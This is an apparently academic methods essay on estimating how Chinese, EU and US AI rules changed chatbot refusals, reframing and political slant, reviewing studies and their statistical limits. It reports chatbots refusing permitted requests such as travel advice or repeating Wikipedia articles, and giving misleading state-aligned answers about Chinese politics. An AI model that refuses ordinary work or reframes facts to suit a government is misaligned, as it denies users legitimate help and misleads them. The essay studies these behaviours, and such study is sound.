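Many researchers test whether the leads differ significantly from zero and treat a non-significant result as support for parallel trends. Roth (2022), in *Pre-test with Caution*, examined how well this test works in 12 published economics papers. For each paper, he calculated how steep a straight-line trend would have to be for the test to detect it 50% or 80% of the time, and how much bias that trend would cause.

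The bias was often about as large as the effect the paper reported. In the worst case, a trend that the test would miss half the time produced a bias larger than the reported effect, and the 95% confidence interval contained the true value only 24% of the time. The results cover only published papers and straight-line trends, but a trend that steepens over time would be harder to detect.

The pre-trend test would have little power in most chatbot studies. If shocks from ordinary releases result in a standard error of 3 points for a lead coefficient, the test has only about a 27% chance of detecting a real pre-trend of 4 points.

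Relying on results that pass the pre-trend test can even increase the bias. Suppose the rule has no effect and the gap between two providers widens from 2 points to 4 to 6 over three months, with the middle month as the reference. If chance lowers the middle figure to 3, the earlier rise shrinks from 2 points to 1, so the test is easier to pass. The later rise also grows from 2 points to 3, so the rule looks more effective. In most of the papers Roth studied, the bias was larger among simulated results that passed the test than among all simulated results.

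The test still screens out some bad comparisons. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated data with a moderate pre-trend and a policy that had no effect. Researchers would have wrongly found an effect in 72% of all runs and in 25% of those that passed the test. The 25% rate is still five times the 5% that the significance level is supposed to allow.

An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the pre-trend is too large to ignore. The team states the largest pre-trend it would consider negligible, then tests whether the data are precise enough to rule out a larger one. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) applied this to an earlier published study and found that the study's reported effects might reflect differences in trends that the usual tests could not detect. Few chatbot studies could pass such a test. With a standard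 error of 3 points, a measured lead of zero is still compatible with a true lead of 5 points.

### Putting bounds on the effect

A team that can't rule out different trends can ask how different they would have to be to overturn its result. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, assume that the trend violation in each period after the event is at most M̄ times the largest one before it. With one pre-trend and one period after the event, this gives:

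estimate − M̄ × |pre-trend| ≤ effect ≤ estimate + M̄ × |pre-trend|

In the quarterly example, the estimate is 6 points and the pre-trend is 4:

| M̄ | Range for the effect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 4 to 8 points |
| 1 | 2 to 10 points |
| 1.5 | 0 to 12 points |

The claim that the rule increased refusals stands unless the trend violation after the date was at least 1.5 times as large as the one before. Violations can add up across quarters, so with M̄ at 1 the range for the second quarter would be 8 points either side of that quarter's estimate. These ranges leave out sampling error. Rambachan and Roth's method accounts for it, but needs reliable standard errors, which are hard to get with one exposed provider.

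Rambachan and Roth also offer a version for trends that change smoothly. If the gap was widening by 4 points a quarter and that pace could change by at most 1 point, the effect is between 1 and 3 points. This version suits slow drift, such as a gradual change in what users ask. Chatbots tend to change abruptly with new releases, so the version with M̄ usually suits them better.

Both versions assume that the provider did not act early. Fenaroli drops this assumption and uses the announcement date to estimate how much of the pre-trend was anticipation. Nobody can anticipate a rule before hearing about it, so any pre-trend from before the announcement must be a trend violation.

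Suppose the draft in the example came out at the start of the last quarter before the rule, and the gap had never moved by more than 1 point a quarter until then. If trend violations stayed within 1 point after the draft, anticipation contributed between 3 and 5 points to the 4-point change (more than 4 if the trend moved the gap the other way). The effect is then between 6 + 3 − 1 = 8 and 6 + 5 + 1 = 12 points, a range that no longer includes the original estimate of 6.

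This works only if the draft came as a surprise. Fenaroli applies the method to Medicare Part D, the US programme that began covering older people's prescription drugs in January 2006. The programme became law in December 2003, so people had two years in which they could put off buying drugs until coverage began. Such delays lower spending before the start and exaggerate the later rise. When Fenaroli allowed for anticipation, the finding that the programme raised drug spending became less robust, but it still held as long as trends diverged no more after the start than before it.

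*From Pre-Trends to Bounds* (2022) derives other bounds that allow for both problems, which are wider than its bounds for either problem alone. With either approach, a chatbot archive that begins after the draft is of limited use because it contains no period free of anticipation.

### Several milestones of one law

For a law with several milestones, a team could estimate the cumulative path, meaning how far outputs have moved since before the first milestone, or the separate effect of each step. Suppose the gap between an exposed and a control provider is zero before a draft, 3 points after it, 5 after the final text and 9 once the duties begin. If the comparison is sound, the law as a whole has added 9 points to the gap so far.

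The increases of 3 points after the draft, 2 after the final text and 4 after the duties began don't show how much each milestone contributed. The 2 points after the final text may come from work the company began when it read the draft, and some of the last 4 may also come from work already under way. The cumulative path is therefore easier to defend than a separate estimate for each milestone, and for most laws it is also more useful.

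A team can separate the steps only if providers reach them at different times. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* (2024) compares units that have been through both events with units that have been through only one, and assumes that the effects are additive. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (2020) applies a similar approach to a single policy that changes several times. *Using did_multiplegt_dyn to Estimate Event-Study Effects in Complex Designs* (de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues, 2025) presents software for this kind of work and includes an example in which one policy always follows another.

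China's security assessments might allow a comparison between providers that complete them at different times. Suppose two public chatbots come under the Interim Measures on the same day, but one provider completes its assessment in August and the other in November. If refusals rise by 7 points at the first provider between August and October and by 3 points at the second, the assessment seems to have added 4 points. That estimate is probably too low, because the second provider would have been preparing for its own assessment during those months.

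The steps can't be separated if every provider faces the same dates and the dates are close together. China's final Measures took effect 33 days after publication. Even a company that updates its chatbot every six weeks on average has a 46% chance of making no update in that time, in which case its next release would reflect both milestones.

Sometimes even the cumulative path cannot be estimated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models during negotiations. No archive of today's chatbots predates the proposal. A team can still measure what changed when enforcement began in August 2026, but it should not present that change as the effect of the whole Act.

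### Old and new models under a transition period

The EU's transition period gives models released before 2 August 2025 two extra years to comply. Using these models as controls for newer ones is a problem because providers choose when to release their models.

Suppose a company has two models ready in July 2025. One refuses 10% of borderline requests about pathogens and the other refuses 30%. The company releases the permissive model in July, to gain two extra years, and the cautious one in August. A comparison of the two would show a 20-point effect, even though the rule changed only the order of release and not either model's answers.

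Old and new models would differ even if no company had timed a release around the law, because newer models are usually more capable, have more recent training data and refuse requests differently. The law may also affect older models, since a company can apply the same filter to every model it sells or start preparing old models for 2027.

A cluster of releases just before 2 August 2025 would suggest that companies were trying to beat the deadline. But each provider makes only a few releases a year, so the absence of a cluster would prove little. Pre-deadline statements about when a model was due are better evidence. A company can also launch a model in the US months before launching it in the EU, so the team needs the EU release date.

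Following one old model through its own deadline in August 2027 would avoid comparing different models. But the provider can withdraw the model first, as OpenAI plans to do with its main text models from that period. The series would then end before the deadline, and it would be hard to tell whether the law had influenced the decision.

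## What has been measured around China's 2023 measures

China's Interim Measures were predicted to make chatbots in mainland China refuse or reframe more questions about Chinese politics from around August 2023. Several research teams have since found that Chinese models do both more often than foreign ones. But nearly all the models they tested came out after the Measures took effect, so the results are much better evidence of how Chinese models behave than of what the Measures changed.

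### Nine models and 145 questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They queried seven of the models in 2023 and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, in 2025.

The 145 questions about Chinese politics came from three sources: events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it blocked the whole site in 2015. None of these sources depends on how any chatbot behaves, so the list can be used at other dates.

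Pan and Xu held 100 conversations with each model (fewer with Ernie Bot) and asked all 145 questions in random order in each conversation. They counted a reply as a refusal if it was short and contained a phrase such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This rule agreed with human and model judgements more than 90% of the time. The phrases also included "I do not know", so a reply could count as a refusal when the model lacked information about an obscure dissident.

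They called an answer "completely inaccurate" if it left out the key facts. An answer about the journalist Gao Yu, for example, had to say that she is a journalist and that she was arrested. The results for Chinese-language prompts were:

| Model | Queried in | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% | between 8% and 22% |
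| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| Five American models | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 2.8% | 6% to 10% (GPT models only) |

The last column probably makes BaiChuan look better than it is, because a model that refuses most questions has fewer chances to be wrong. If the percentages are shares of all replies, and refusals don't count as inaccurate, about 21% of the answers BaiChuan gave were completely inaccurate. The figure is about 34% for DeepSeek and 9% for ChatGLM, which is about the same as for the GPT models.

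Some inaccurate answers disputed the question. Asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one. Others left out the essential point, and an answer on internet censorship never mentioned the Great Firewall. Still others made things up, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. That could be an ordinary hallucination, though a model may hallucinate about Liu because censors removed him from its training text.

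The Chinese models also gave shorter answers, even after Pan and Xu excluded refusals. BaiChuan's replies averaged only 172 characters.

These figures come from APIs and may understate what app users experienced. In manual tests, some prompts led Ernie Bot to suggest changing the topic and then erase the conversation.

### Checks on language and topic

To test whether training data explains why Chinese models refuse more often than American ones, Pan and Xu asked every model except Ernie Bot the same questions in both Chinese and English. Models refused more often in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu conclude that training data can't explain the whole gap.

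Comparing a model's answers in Chinese and English can't rule out training data on its own, because a model that learned from censored Chinese text may have the same gaps in English. The size of the language effect also varies between studies. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that can interpret images. Replies favoured the Chinese government's official account in 16.0% of trials in Chinese and 5.9% in English. The difference between models from China (12.9%) and other models (4.0%) was slightly smaller. The researchers don't use the language effect to rule out training data.

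Pan and Xu's second check is more persuasive. They picked 30 of the 145 questions as less sensitive and searched for each topic on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, to confirm that information about it was available. The Chinese models refused far fewer of these questions, and their answers were about as long as the American models' answers. If the Chinese models were less capable or more cautious in general, the gap between them and the American models should have been similar on both kinds of question.

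The check is like a difference-in-differences that compares topics instead of dates, so it can show that the restrictions target politics but not when they began. Chinese censorship of these subjects is much older than the Measures. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) points to the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and rules on online content from 2020. Even without the Measures, Chinese companies would have had to follow those rules and might have restricted their chatbots.

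In a more precise test of the same kind, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models requests that were identical except for the setting, which was China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse the version set in China. They were also more sensitive to whether a request would help people organise than to whether it criticised the government, even for peaceful pro-government rallies.

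That second pattern closely resembles what researchers found on Chinese social media in 2013, ten years before the Measures. It is good evidence that the models reproduce Chinese censorship, but not that the 2023 rules are the reason. Liu and colleagues similarly note that comparisons between countries can't isolate the effect of regulation, because models from different countries also differ in training data, architecture and company choices. In their data, the average gap in political refusals between Chinese and other models also depended on which models they included.

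### One model from before August 2023

Pan and Xu also plotted refusal rates against release dates, which is the closest anyone has come to a before-after comparison for the Measures. ChatGLM, which derives from a version released before 15 August 2023, refused 10% of the questions. The other three Chinese models, released later, refused 60%, 36% and 32%, an average of about 43%, or about 33 percentage points more than ChatGLM. American models hardly differed between the two periods, so subtracting their change would leave the gap between 30 and 36 points.

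A rise of 33 points would be a very large effect, and it is in the predicted direction. But the whole "before" period consists of one model from one company. Suppose the Measures had no effect and the four models were *exchangeable*, meaning that each was equally likely to have any of the four refusal rates. The earliest model would then have the lowest rate one time in four:

p = 1/4 = 0.25

A wider gap or more conversations couldn't lower this figure, because there would still be only one early model. If the comparison used only the three Chinese models from 2023, the chance would be one in three.

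More early models would lower the smallest possible p-value. Three early and three later models could reach the 5% level if every early model refused less often than every later one, because only one of the 20 ways to choose three models from six picks the three with the lowest refusal rates.

Even the one-in-four figure depends on the companies being otherwise alike, which is doubtful. BaiChuan and Ernie Bot faced the same rules in the same year, yet their refusal rates differed by 28 points, more than the 22 points between Ernie Bot and ChatGLM. Pan and Xu suggest that ChatGLM's academic origins may explain its low rate. Ernie Bot, by contrast, came from Baidu, which already censored its search results and presumably had lists of banned subjects ready to use.

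The choice of companies matters a lot. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in DeepSeek's R1, also tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B on 10,030 sensitive prompts, and QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13. If Pan and Xu had included QwQ-32B and it had refused almost none of their questions, ChatGLM would have had the second-lowest refusal rate of five models rather than the lowest of four, and the gap would have shrunk from 33 points to about 22. However, the two studies used different prompts, and QwQ-32B may have reframed answers instead of refusing.

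Anticipation would bias the comparison in the opposite direction. If the tested version of ChatGLM came out after the draft of 11 April 2023, its 10% may already include some early compliance, and the 33 points would understate the effect. Pan and Xu's table lists only the year for each model. Even an exact release date wouldn't be enough to rule out a filter added later by the provider, which could have affected the answers if the researchers queried ChatGLM through an API after August.

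Pan and Xu call the pattern suggestive, describe their study as observational and cross-sectional, and don't claim to have measured the effect of the Measures. Their reading is right, and the pattern is a good reason to look for more models from early 2023.

### Fewer refusals and more reframing

A study that measured only refusals could also get the direction of change wrong. Yang and colleagues tested four successive models from Alibaba's Qwen series, collecting 2,412 replies from each. Most of the prompts asked about politically sensitive images, and some named a person or event in text. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was *state-aligned*, a form of reframing that advances the government's official account. In one state-aligned reply, a model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade".

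| Model | Release | Refused | State-aligned | Median answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | August 2024 | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 characters |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | January 2025 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 characters |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | September 2025 | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 characters |
| Qwen3.5-9B | November 2025 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 characters |

The share of Qwen's replies that were either refusals or state-aligned rose from at most 14% to at least 33%, even though the refusal rate fell by about half. Tracking only refusals would therefore suggest that Qwen had become more open. A search for typical refusal phrases would not have revealed the increase, since in Yang and colleagues' data it caught 73% of refusals but only 4.6% of state-aligned answers.

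The rise in state-aligned answers may have causes other than policy. The newest model is larger than the first and has a different architecture. Its answers are also about four times as long, which leaves more room for an official phrase.

The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, could also have contributed to the rise. It found only 44% of the replies that a majority of three human experts considered state-aligned, so the true rates are probably higher than those in the table. Open praise for the official position rose from 47% to 75% of state-aligned replies. Such praise is presumably easier to spot than a quiet substitution, so the judge may have missed fewer cases in the newer models. This is unlikely to explain the whole trend, because the measured rate rose almost sevenfold.

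Four models are too few for any statistical test to establish the trend. Four rates can be ordered in 24 ways, so even if the rate rises with every model, the two-sided p-value is 2/24, or 0.083, the value Yang and colleagues report. They therefore call the shift descriptive.

The series can't be used to estimate the effect of the Measures, because it starts a year after they came into force. It also starts six months after TC260-003, the technical document that penalises models both for answering forbidden questions and for refusing permitted ones. A company trying to meet both targets might well train its model to give an acceptable answer instead of refusing, and the Qwen results fit that account. Testing this explanation would require Qwen models from before February 2024.

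Image prompts may also understate how much text chatbots reframe. Across the nine models in the study, replies were state-aligned in 36.5% of trials when the prompt named a person or event, but in 9.8% when it showed an image of the same subject. Refusals were also more common with names (25.0% against 1.4%). In some image trials, the model may not have recognised the subject.

Ko's test of 17 models on Taiwan's status is broadly consistent with the Qwen trend but adds little evidence for it. Qwen 2.5 72B passed three of ten prompts in Chinese and two in English, while the newer Qwen3 Max passed none in either language. Refusing to answer and repeating the official position both counted as failures, so the scores can't show which became more common. Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, did most of the scoring himself.

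### A benchmark based on the 2024 standard

Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the standard itself in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*. They asked 20 models 2,303 questions in Chinese and had three judge models vote on whether each reply complied. In a check on 249 questions, the vote matched the majority view of three legal experts 98.8% of the time.

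Yi-34B, a Chinese model, complied on 73.2% of the questions, compared with 91.6% for GLM-4.7, 96.8% for Kimi-K2 and 98.0% for Qwen3. A model from the French company Mistral also scored poorly. Cui and colleagues suggest that Yi-34B and the Mistral model did badly because they came out before 2024, and so before TC260-003 set out what the Chinese authorities expected.

This explanation may be right for Yi-34B, but the Mistral result counts against it. Mistral, a French company, had little reason to train its models to a Chinese standard before or after February 2024. If its old model scored poorly too, the cause may be something older models share, such as weaker safety training.

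The scores of newer foreign models suggest the same. Claude 4.5 complied on 98.3% of the questions, more than any of the Chinese models listed above, and GPT-5.1 complied on 95.7%. If general safety training can produce such scores without Chinese regulation, it could also account for much of the difference between Yi-34B and Qwen3. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a recent model, scored 84.2%, slightly below DeepSeek-7B, a small Chinese model.

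The benchmark provides even less evidence about August 2023. The period "before 2024" includes four and a half months when the Measures were in force, so Yi-34B may have come out after they took effect. A model can also comply by refusing, so a higher score could reflect more refusals, more reframing or better answers to harmless questions.

The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on China's constitution and "socialist core values", and much narrower on commercial law-breaking. A researcher planning an event study could treat questions from the first two categories as exposed to the measures and use the commercial ones as controls.

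### The 2025 enforcement campaign

The CAC's campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" ran from April to July 2025. It is a promising event to study because the agency's published account names companies and describes what they changed. According to the passage Pan and Xu quote, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources, and 360 and DeepInsight Technology made their systems more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

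The agency had an interest in presenting the campaign as a success, so its account needs checking against the chatbots' replies. It is also unclear whether blocking should have risen or fallen overall, because more accurate blocking could mean catching more forbidden questions, blocking fewer harmless ones, or both. A study would need to score the two kinds of question separately.

DeepSeek's treatment of Taiwan changed around this time. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that when the AI Watchman team asked DeepSeek about Taiwan in February 2025, it refused in Chinese, English, Spanish and French but answered in Russian. In April, when the team asked it to repeat a passage from Wikipedia's article on Taiwan, DeepSeek no longer refused but instead wrote that Taiwan was an "inalienable part of China". The Qwen series shows the same change from refusal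 to reframing.

The campaign is an unlikely cause because DeepSeek's answer had probably changed before the CAC posted its public notice on 30 April 2025. An ordinary model update could also explain the change. By the summer, DeepSeek's API name pointed to DeepSeek-V3-0324, whose label suggests a release on 24 March. If the name already pointed to that version in April, the two tests compared different models. DeepSeek could still have trained the new version with the regulator in mind. A pair of replies can't show that, but someone with access to both versions could investigate further.

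AI Watchman's regular monitoring began in July 2025, when the campaign was already ending, so it can't provide the missing baseline. Its data do suggest that DeepSeek would be a good subject for a future study. Over the first few rounds, DeepSeek refused in some rounds but not others on only 7 of 3,121 articles in English and 3 in Chinese, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. Because DeepSeek's refusals vary so little by chance, even a small change at a future milestone should be visible, although reframing would still need to be measured separately.

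The campaign also falls between the Qwen releases of January and September 2025. State-aligned answers rose by 14.2 points between those two models, the largest of the three increases in the series, but the campaign would coincide with the largest increase by chance one time in three. The next increase, of 11.6 points, ended in November 2025, the month the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect. There are so many Chinese rules that a researcher could find one to match almost any release.

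### What a comparison across August 2023 would need

Yang and colleagues mention no earlier study that compares one company's models from before and after August 2023, and there may not be one. Such a study should be possible for models with open weights, because old versions can still be run. Zhipu AI released ChatGLM2-6B in June 2023 and ChatGLM3-6B in October, and Baichuan released Baichuan-13B in July and Baichuan 2 in September. Comparing each company with itself would remove the lasting differences between companies that weaken Pan and Xu's comparison.

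A convincing version would need:

- pairs of models from several Chinese companies, matched as closely as possible in size and type of training
- similar pairs from foreign companies over the same months, to show how much new releases changed anyway
- Pan and Xu's 145 questions, with matching questions about another country, as in Liu and colleagues' test
- a fixed scorer that records reframing as well as refusals
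- release dates from the developers' own records, so that versions from before the April draft can be analysed separately.

The controls should include questions that have nothing to do with China. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rocks nearby carry inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. If such refusals became more common after a rule, travel questions about China would be poor controls.

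A permutation test can reach the 5% level only with at least three Chinese and three foreign pairs. If refusals rose more at all three Chinese companies than at any foreign one, the p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05. With four of each, it would be 1/70, or about 0.014.

Early and late compliance would remain a problem even with enough companies. A model released in July 2023 may already reflect the April draft, while one released in September may have had most of its training before the final text came out. Adding the first releases of 2024 would give companies more time to respond, but TC260-003 came out that February, so the later models might reflect both the 2023 measures and TC260-003.

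Open weights don't include the filters companies add to their chatbots, so weights released before and after the measures could behave alike even if the companies had complied. Only chatbot replies saved at the time can show whether they did. A few dozen from Chinese chatbots in early 2023 would be valuable if they had dates and exact prompts.

Pan and Xu's data, posted on the public archive Harvard Dataverse, could serve as a baseline for later milestones. If the files include the full replies that BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Ernie Bot gave in 2023, another team could put the same questions to the companies' current models and score both sets of replies together. Any changes could reflect three years of model development, the 2024 standard or the 2025 campaign, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of any one rule, but it would show whether each company's chatbot now refuses less and reframes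 more than it did in 2023.

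## What has been measured around US and EU milestones

More chatbot data survives from the summer of 2025 than from August 2023. A few teams were already collecting replies when the US issued its order on "woke AI" and the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect. They were tracking refusals or political slant in general, and none set out to estimate the effect of either rule. Their data rarely includes a usable measurement from before the milestone.

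### AI Watchman's articles and prompts

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* chose the Wikipedia articles for AI Watchman by taking 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and adding 20 that earlier research had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese web. It sorted the 421 topics into 52 categories and searched Wikipedia for up to ten relevant articles on each topic. Some articles fit several topics, so the final list has 3,121 different articles.

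Each prompt consists of "repeat after me:" and the full text of a Wikipedia article. A model that complies should return the same text, so the team knows what a complete reply looks like. Because Wikipedia's tone is neutral, a model also has little reason to refuse an article apart from its subject. But few people ask a chatbot to repeat an encyclopedia article. The median article is about 19,000 characters long, and a model that won't copy that much text about a war might still answer a question about it.

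To count refusals, the team read each model's first round of replies and listed its refusal phrases, such as "I can't repeat". The system then searches later replies for those phrases. GPT-5's refusals were worded so differently from GPT-4.1's that the team had to write an almost entirely new list.

The count shows an expected difference between the models. DeepSeek refused about 31% of articles on subjects sensitive in China, compared with 4.9% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for GPT-5.

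### Incomplete rounds and a missing baseline

The table shows the moderation tool and DeepSeek rounds closest to 2 August 2025, when the EU's duties began. It also includes a later DeepSeek round and all the rounds the paper lists for the GPT models. The totals exceed 3,121, apparently because articles on two topics count twice.

| System | Round dated (2025) | Entries tested | Refused or flagged | Rate |
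|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 28 July | 3,774 | 90 | 2.38% |
| | 4 August | 2,895 | 62 | 2.14% |
| | 11 August | 3,774 | 89 | 2.36% |
| DeepSeek (English) | 1 August | 3,774 | 95 | 2.52% |
| | 14 August | 3,774 | 96 | 2.54% |
| | 29 August | 1,480 | 69 | 4.66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18 August | 2,650 | 95 | 3.58% |
| | 26 August | 3,774 | 183 | 4.85% |
| | 1 September | 3,774 | 194 | 5.14% |
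| GPT-5 | 15 August | 3,774 | 29 | 0.77% |
| | 29 August | 2,650 | 28 | 1.06% |
| | 2 September | 3,774 | 44 | 1.17% |

Incomplete rounds can make a model appear to have changed. The first round after the EU's duties began left out 879 entries, and the moderation tool's rate dipped in that round and recovered a week later. The dip could be mistaken for an effect of the AI Act. DeepSeek's rate appears to have nearly doubled in late August, in a round that covered only 39% of the entries. That round produced 69 refusals, compared with 94 to 98 in each complete round, so most of the missing entries were probably articles that DeepSeek doesn't refuse to repeat. Comparing only the entries that appear in both rounds avoids this problem.

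The GPT rounds in the table all came after the US order of 23 July and the start of the EU's duties. AI Watchman also has GPT-4.1 data from July, but comparing it with September's would mix any effect of the two rules with the effect of retrying with shortened articles, which the team introduced on 15 August. Counting only the first attempt in every round would remove the effect of the retries.

### Refusals about Israel

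The team highlights two sudden changes. In the first, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, while ceasefire negotiations over Gaza were in the news. Refusals by GPT-5 and the moderation tool did not increase.

The evidence for a real change is weak. If the topic has ten articles, the rise amounts to four more refusals. If four articles switched between being answered and being refused, and each was equally likely to switch in either direction, the chance of all four switching in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. This is also only one of 421 topics. The first figure comes from the incomplete round of 18 August, which may have left out some of the ten articles. As noted earlier, a separate test of GPT-4.1's log probabilities found no change in the model that month.

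Metaxa and Engler, writing almost a year later, still call AI Watchman's results preliminary and say only that refusals on Israel "may have" risen.

### The abortion spike and the reruns

The second change has a possible legal trigger in a bill Texas legislators passed on 3 September 2025, which let private individuals sue distributors of abortion pills. In the round dated 2 September, GPT-5's refusals in the abortion category went from 0% to 20%, the highest rate for any category up to then. The rise came from two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The stated reason was "potentially dangerous procedural details" in one reply and "detailed medical instructions or dosages" in another. About a week later, GPT-4.1's rate in the same category reached 30%, or three articles.

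The bill's passage can't explain refusals dated the day before, though the debate leading up to it might. OpenAI's legal exposure was also low, because the bill was aimed at people who distribute pills, which a chatbot repeating an encyclopedia article doesn't do. OpenAI may still have been nervous about giving dosages. Articles on other prescription drugs would have been useful controls, since a rise in refusals there too would suggest that GPT-5's handling of medical instructions had changed in general.

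Two articles on the same topic can also switch by chance. For 62 of the 3,121 articles, GPT-5 answered in some rounds over the summer and refused in others. If those 62 were spread at random among topics of nine articles each, about five of the 421 topics would contain at least two of them.

To check whether the rise was real, the team sent four articles to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Article | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 reruns |
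|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | Regularly refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | Newly refused | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | Never refused | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" (control) | Not refused | 0 |

The third result is the most important for event studies. AI Watchman sends each article only once per round, so an article that GPT-4.1 refuses 75% of the time will appear as "answered" in one round out of four. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of refusing each of ten articles. Even if the model never changes, the topic's refusal rate in a single round could easily be anywhere from 20% to 80%. A jump between two rounds is therefore weak evidence that the model changed, and the earlier round isn't a reliable baseline. With 20 tries per article, the rate would usually stay between 43% and 57%.

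The reruns somewhat support the team's conclusion that refusals about abortion had probably increased. If GPT-4.1 had always refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75% of the time, the chance of it answering in three consecutive rounds would be 1.6%. But the team chose this article because it had never seen GPT-4.1 refuse it, and such a run is more likely to occur by chance in at least one of several similar articles. In the other 12 reruns of "Abortion", GPT-4.1 didn't openly refuse but still failed to repeat the text. Some of the earlier "answers" may have been disguised refusals of this kind, which the phrase search doesn't count.

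The reruns also came after the rise, so they show how strict GPT-4.1 was in September, not in August. They didn't include GPT-5, so they can't confirm the spike closest to the Texas vote. Metaxa and Engler report that GPT-5's rate was back to its earlier level a week later, around the time GPT-4.1's rose. If OpenAI had introduced a single policy for all its models, the two rates would probably have moved together.

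The team sent each article only once, partly because of cost. A full round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5, and the team estimates that weekly rounds of all its language models would cost $11,180 to $14,300 a year. Sending every article 100 times per round would cost 100 times as much, but repeating only the articles a rule might affect would be much cheaper. At the team's prices, sending ten articles to GPT-5 100 times each would cost roughly $40 to $70, so a team tracking a bill could afford a proper baseline for the relevant topic.

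### Political slant and the procurement order

The US order is more about slant than refusals, and several studies have tracked the slant of American models over time. *Changing Tunes* comes closest to what an event study needs. It put 200 questions on 12 political topics to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers drifted, increasingly to the right. The shifts were small overall but larger for some topics and models, and they often coincided with new releases. The models also hedged more over time.

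Both changes are in the direction one might expect from the order. But the study's abstract reports no before-after estimate for the order or any other rule on AI. The study's questions come from real regulatory changes, so some answers may have changed because the policies changed, or because a newer model was trained on more text about them. The link with model releases also doesn't settle whether the order caused the changes, since a company can comply through a release.

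*Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) compared dated versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, using 4,000 answers to political and personality questionnaires. The newer models appeared less left-leaning, though they still had progressive personality profiles. Only GPT-5.2 came out after the order, about 19 months after GPT-4o's first release. A shift between those two models could have happened at any release in between, and one later model isn't enough to tell how much OpenAI's releases normally differ.

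The rightward movement also seems to have started well before the order. *“Turning right”?* ran the Political Compass Test, a quiz that scores economic and social views, more than 3,000 times on several versions of ChatGPT. All the versions scored as left-wing and libertarian, but the newer ones were significantly further right. According to ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*, the shift was clearest in the versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 labelled 1106, which date from November 2023, 20 months before the order and a year before Trump won the 2024 election. This looks like a pre-trend, so some or all of GPT-5.2's shift might have happened without the order.

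*Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, a study from the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, found little movement in chatbots' political leanings. Researchers gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test and a Pew quiz that places people on a left-to-right scale. They copied the wording of a 2024 study by David Rozado to compare results. They asked each question three times in new chats, used the most common answer, and pressed a chatbot up to five times if it declined to answer. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama showed no meaningful move to the right. Grok did on the Political Compass Test, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal".

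Brookings' result doesn't necessarily contradict the drift in *Changing Tunes*, because scoring a quiz by the most common of three answers can easily hide a shift too small to reverse the majority. A chatbot that agreed with a statement 90% of the time in 2024 and 60% of the time in 2025 would usually get the same score in both years.

Brookings reports that in July 2025 Elon Musk called one of Grok's answers "idiotic" and promised to fix it, and that a version released the next day gave a different answer. His public complaint explains that change much better than a procurement order does. Brookings also found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, refused quiz questions far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had, and suggests that Anthropic may have added safeguards. This could be a response to the order, since declining to give political opinions is one way to be neutral,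 but Anthropic also has its own stated goal of political even-handedness, and several of its competitors have similar goals.

If a company responded to political pressure by changing which sources its chatbot cites, a study of quiz answers could also miss the response entirely. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet scored on the left in both quizzes.

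None of these studies tests the procurement order, because they all examined public models or chatbots rather than the versions federal agencies buy. Phan and colleagues' paired-prompt scores measure a more suitable outcome than a political quiz, but they also cover only public models. A direct test would send one set of paired prompts to both the public and federal versions, ideally before and after an agency amended its contract, and would require help from an agency or the company.

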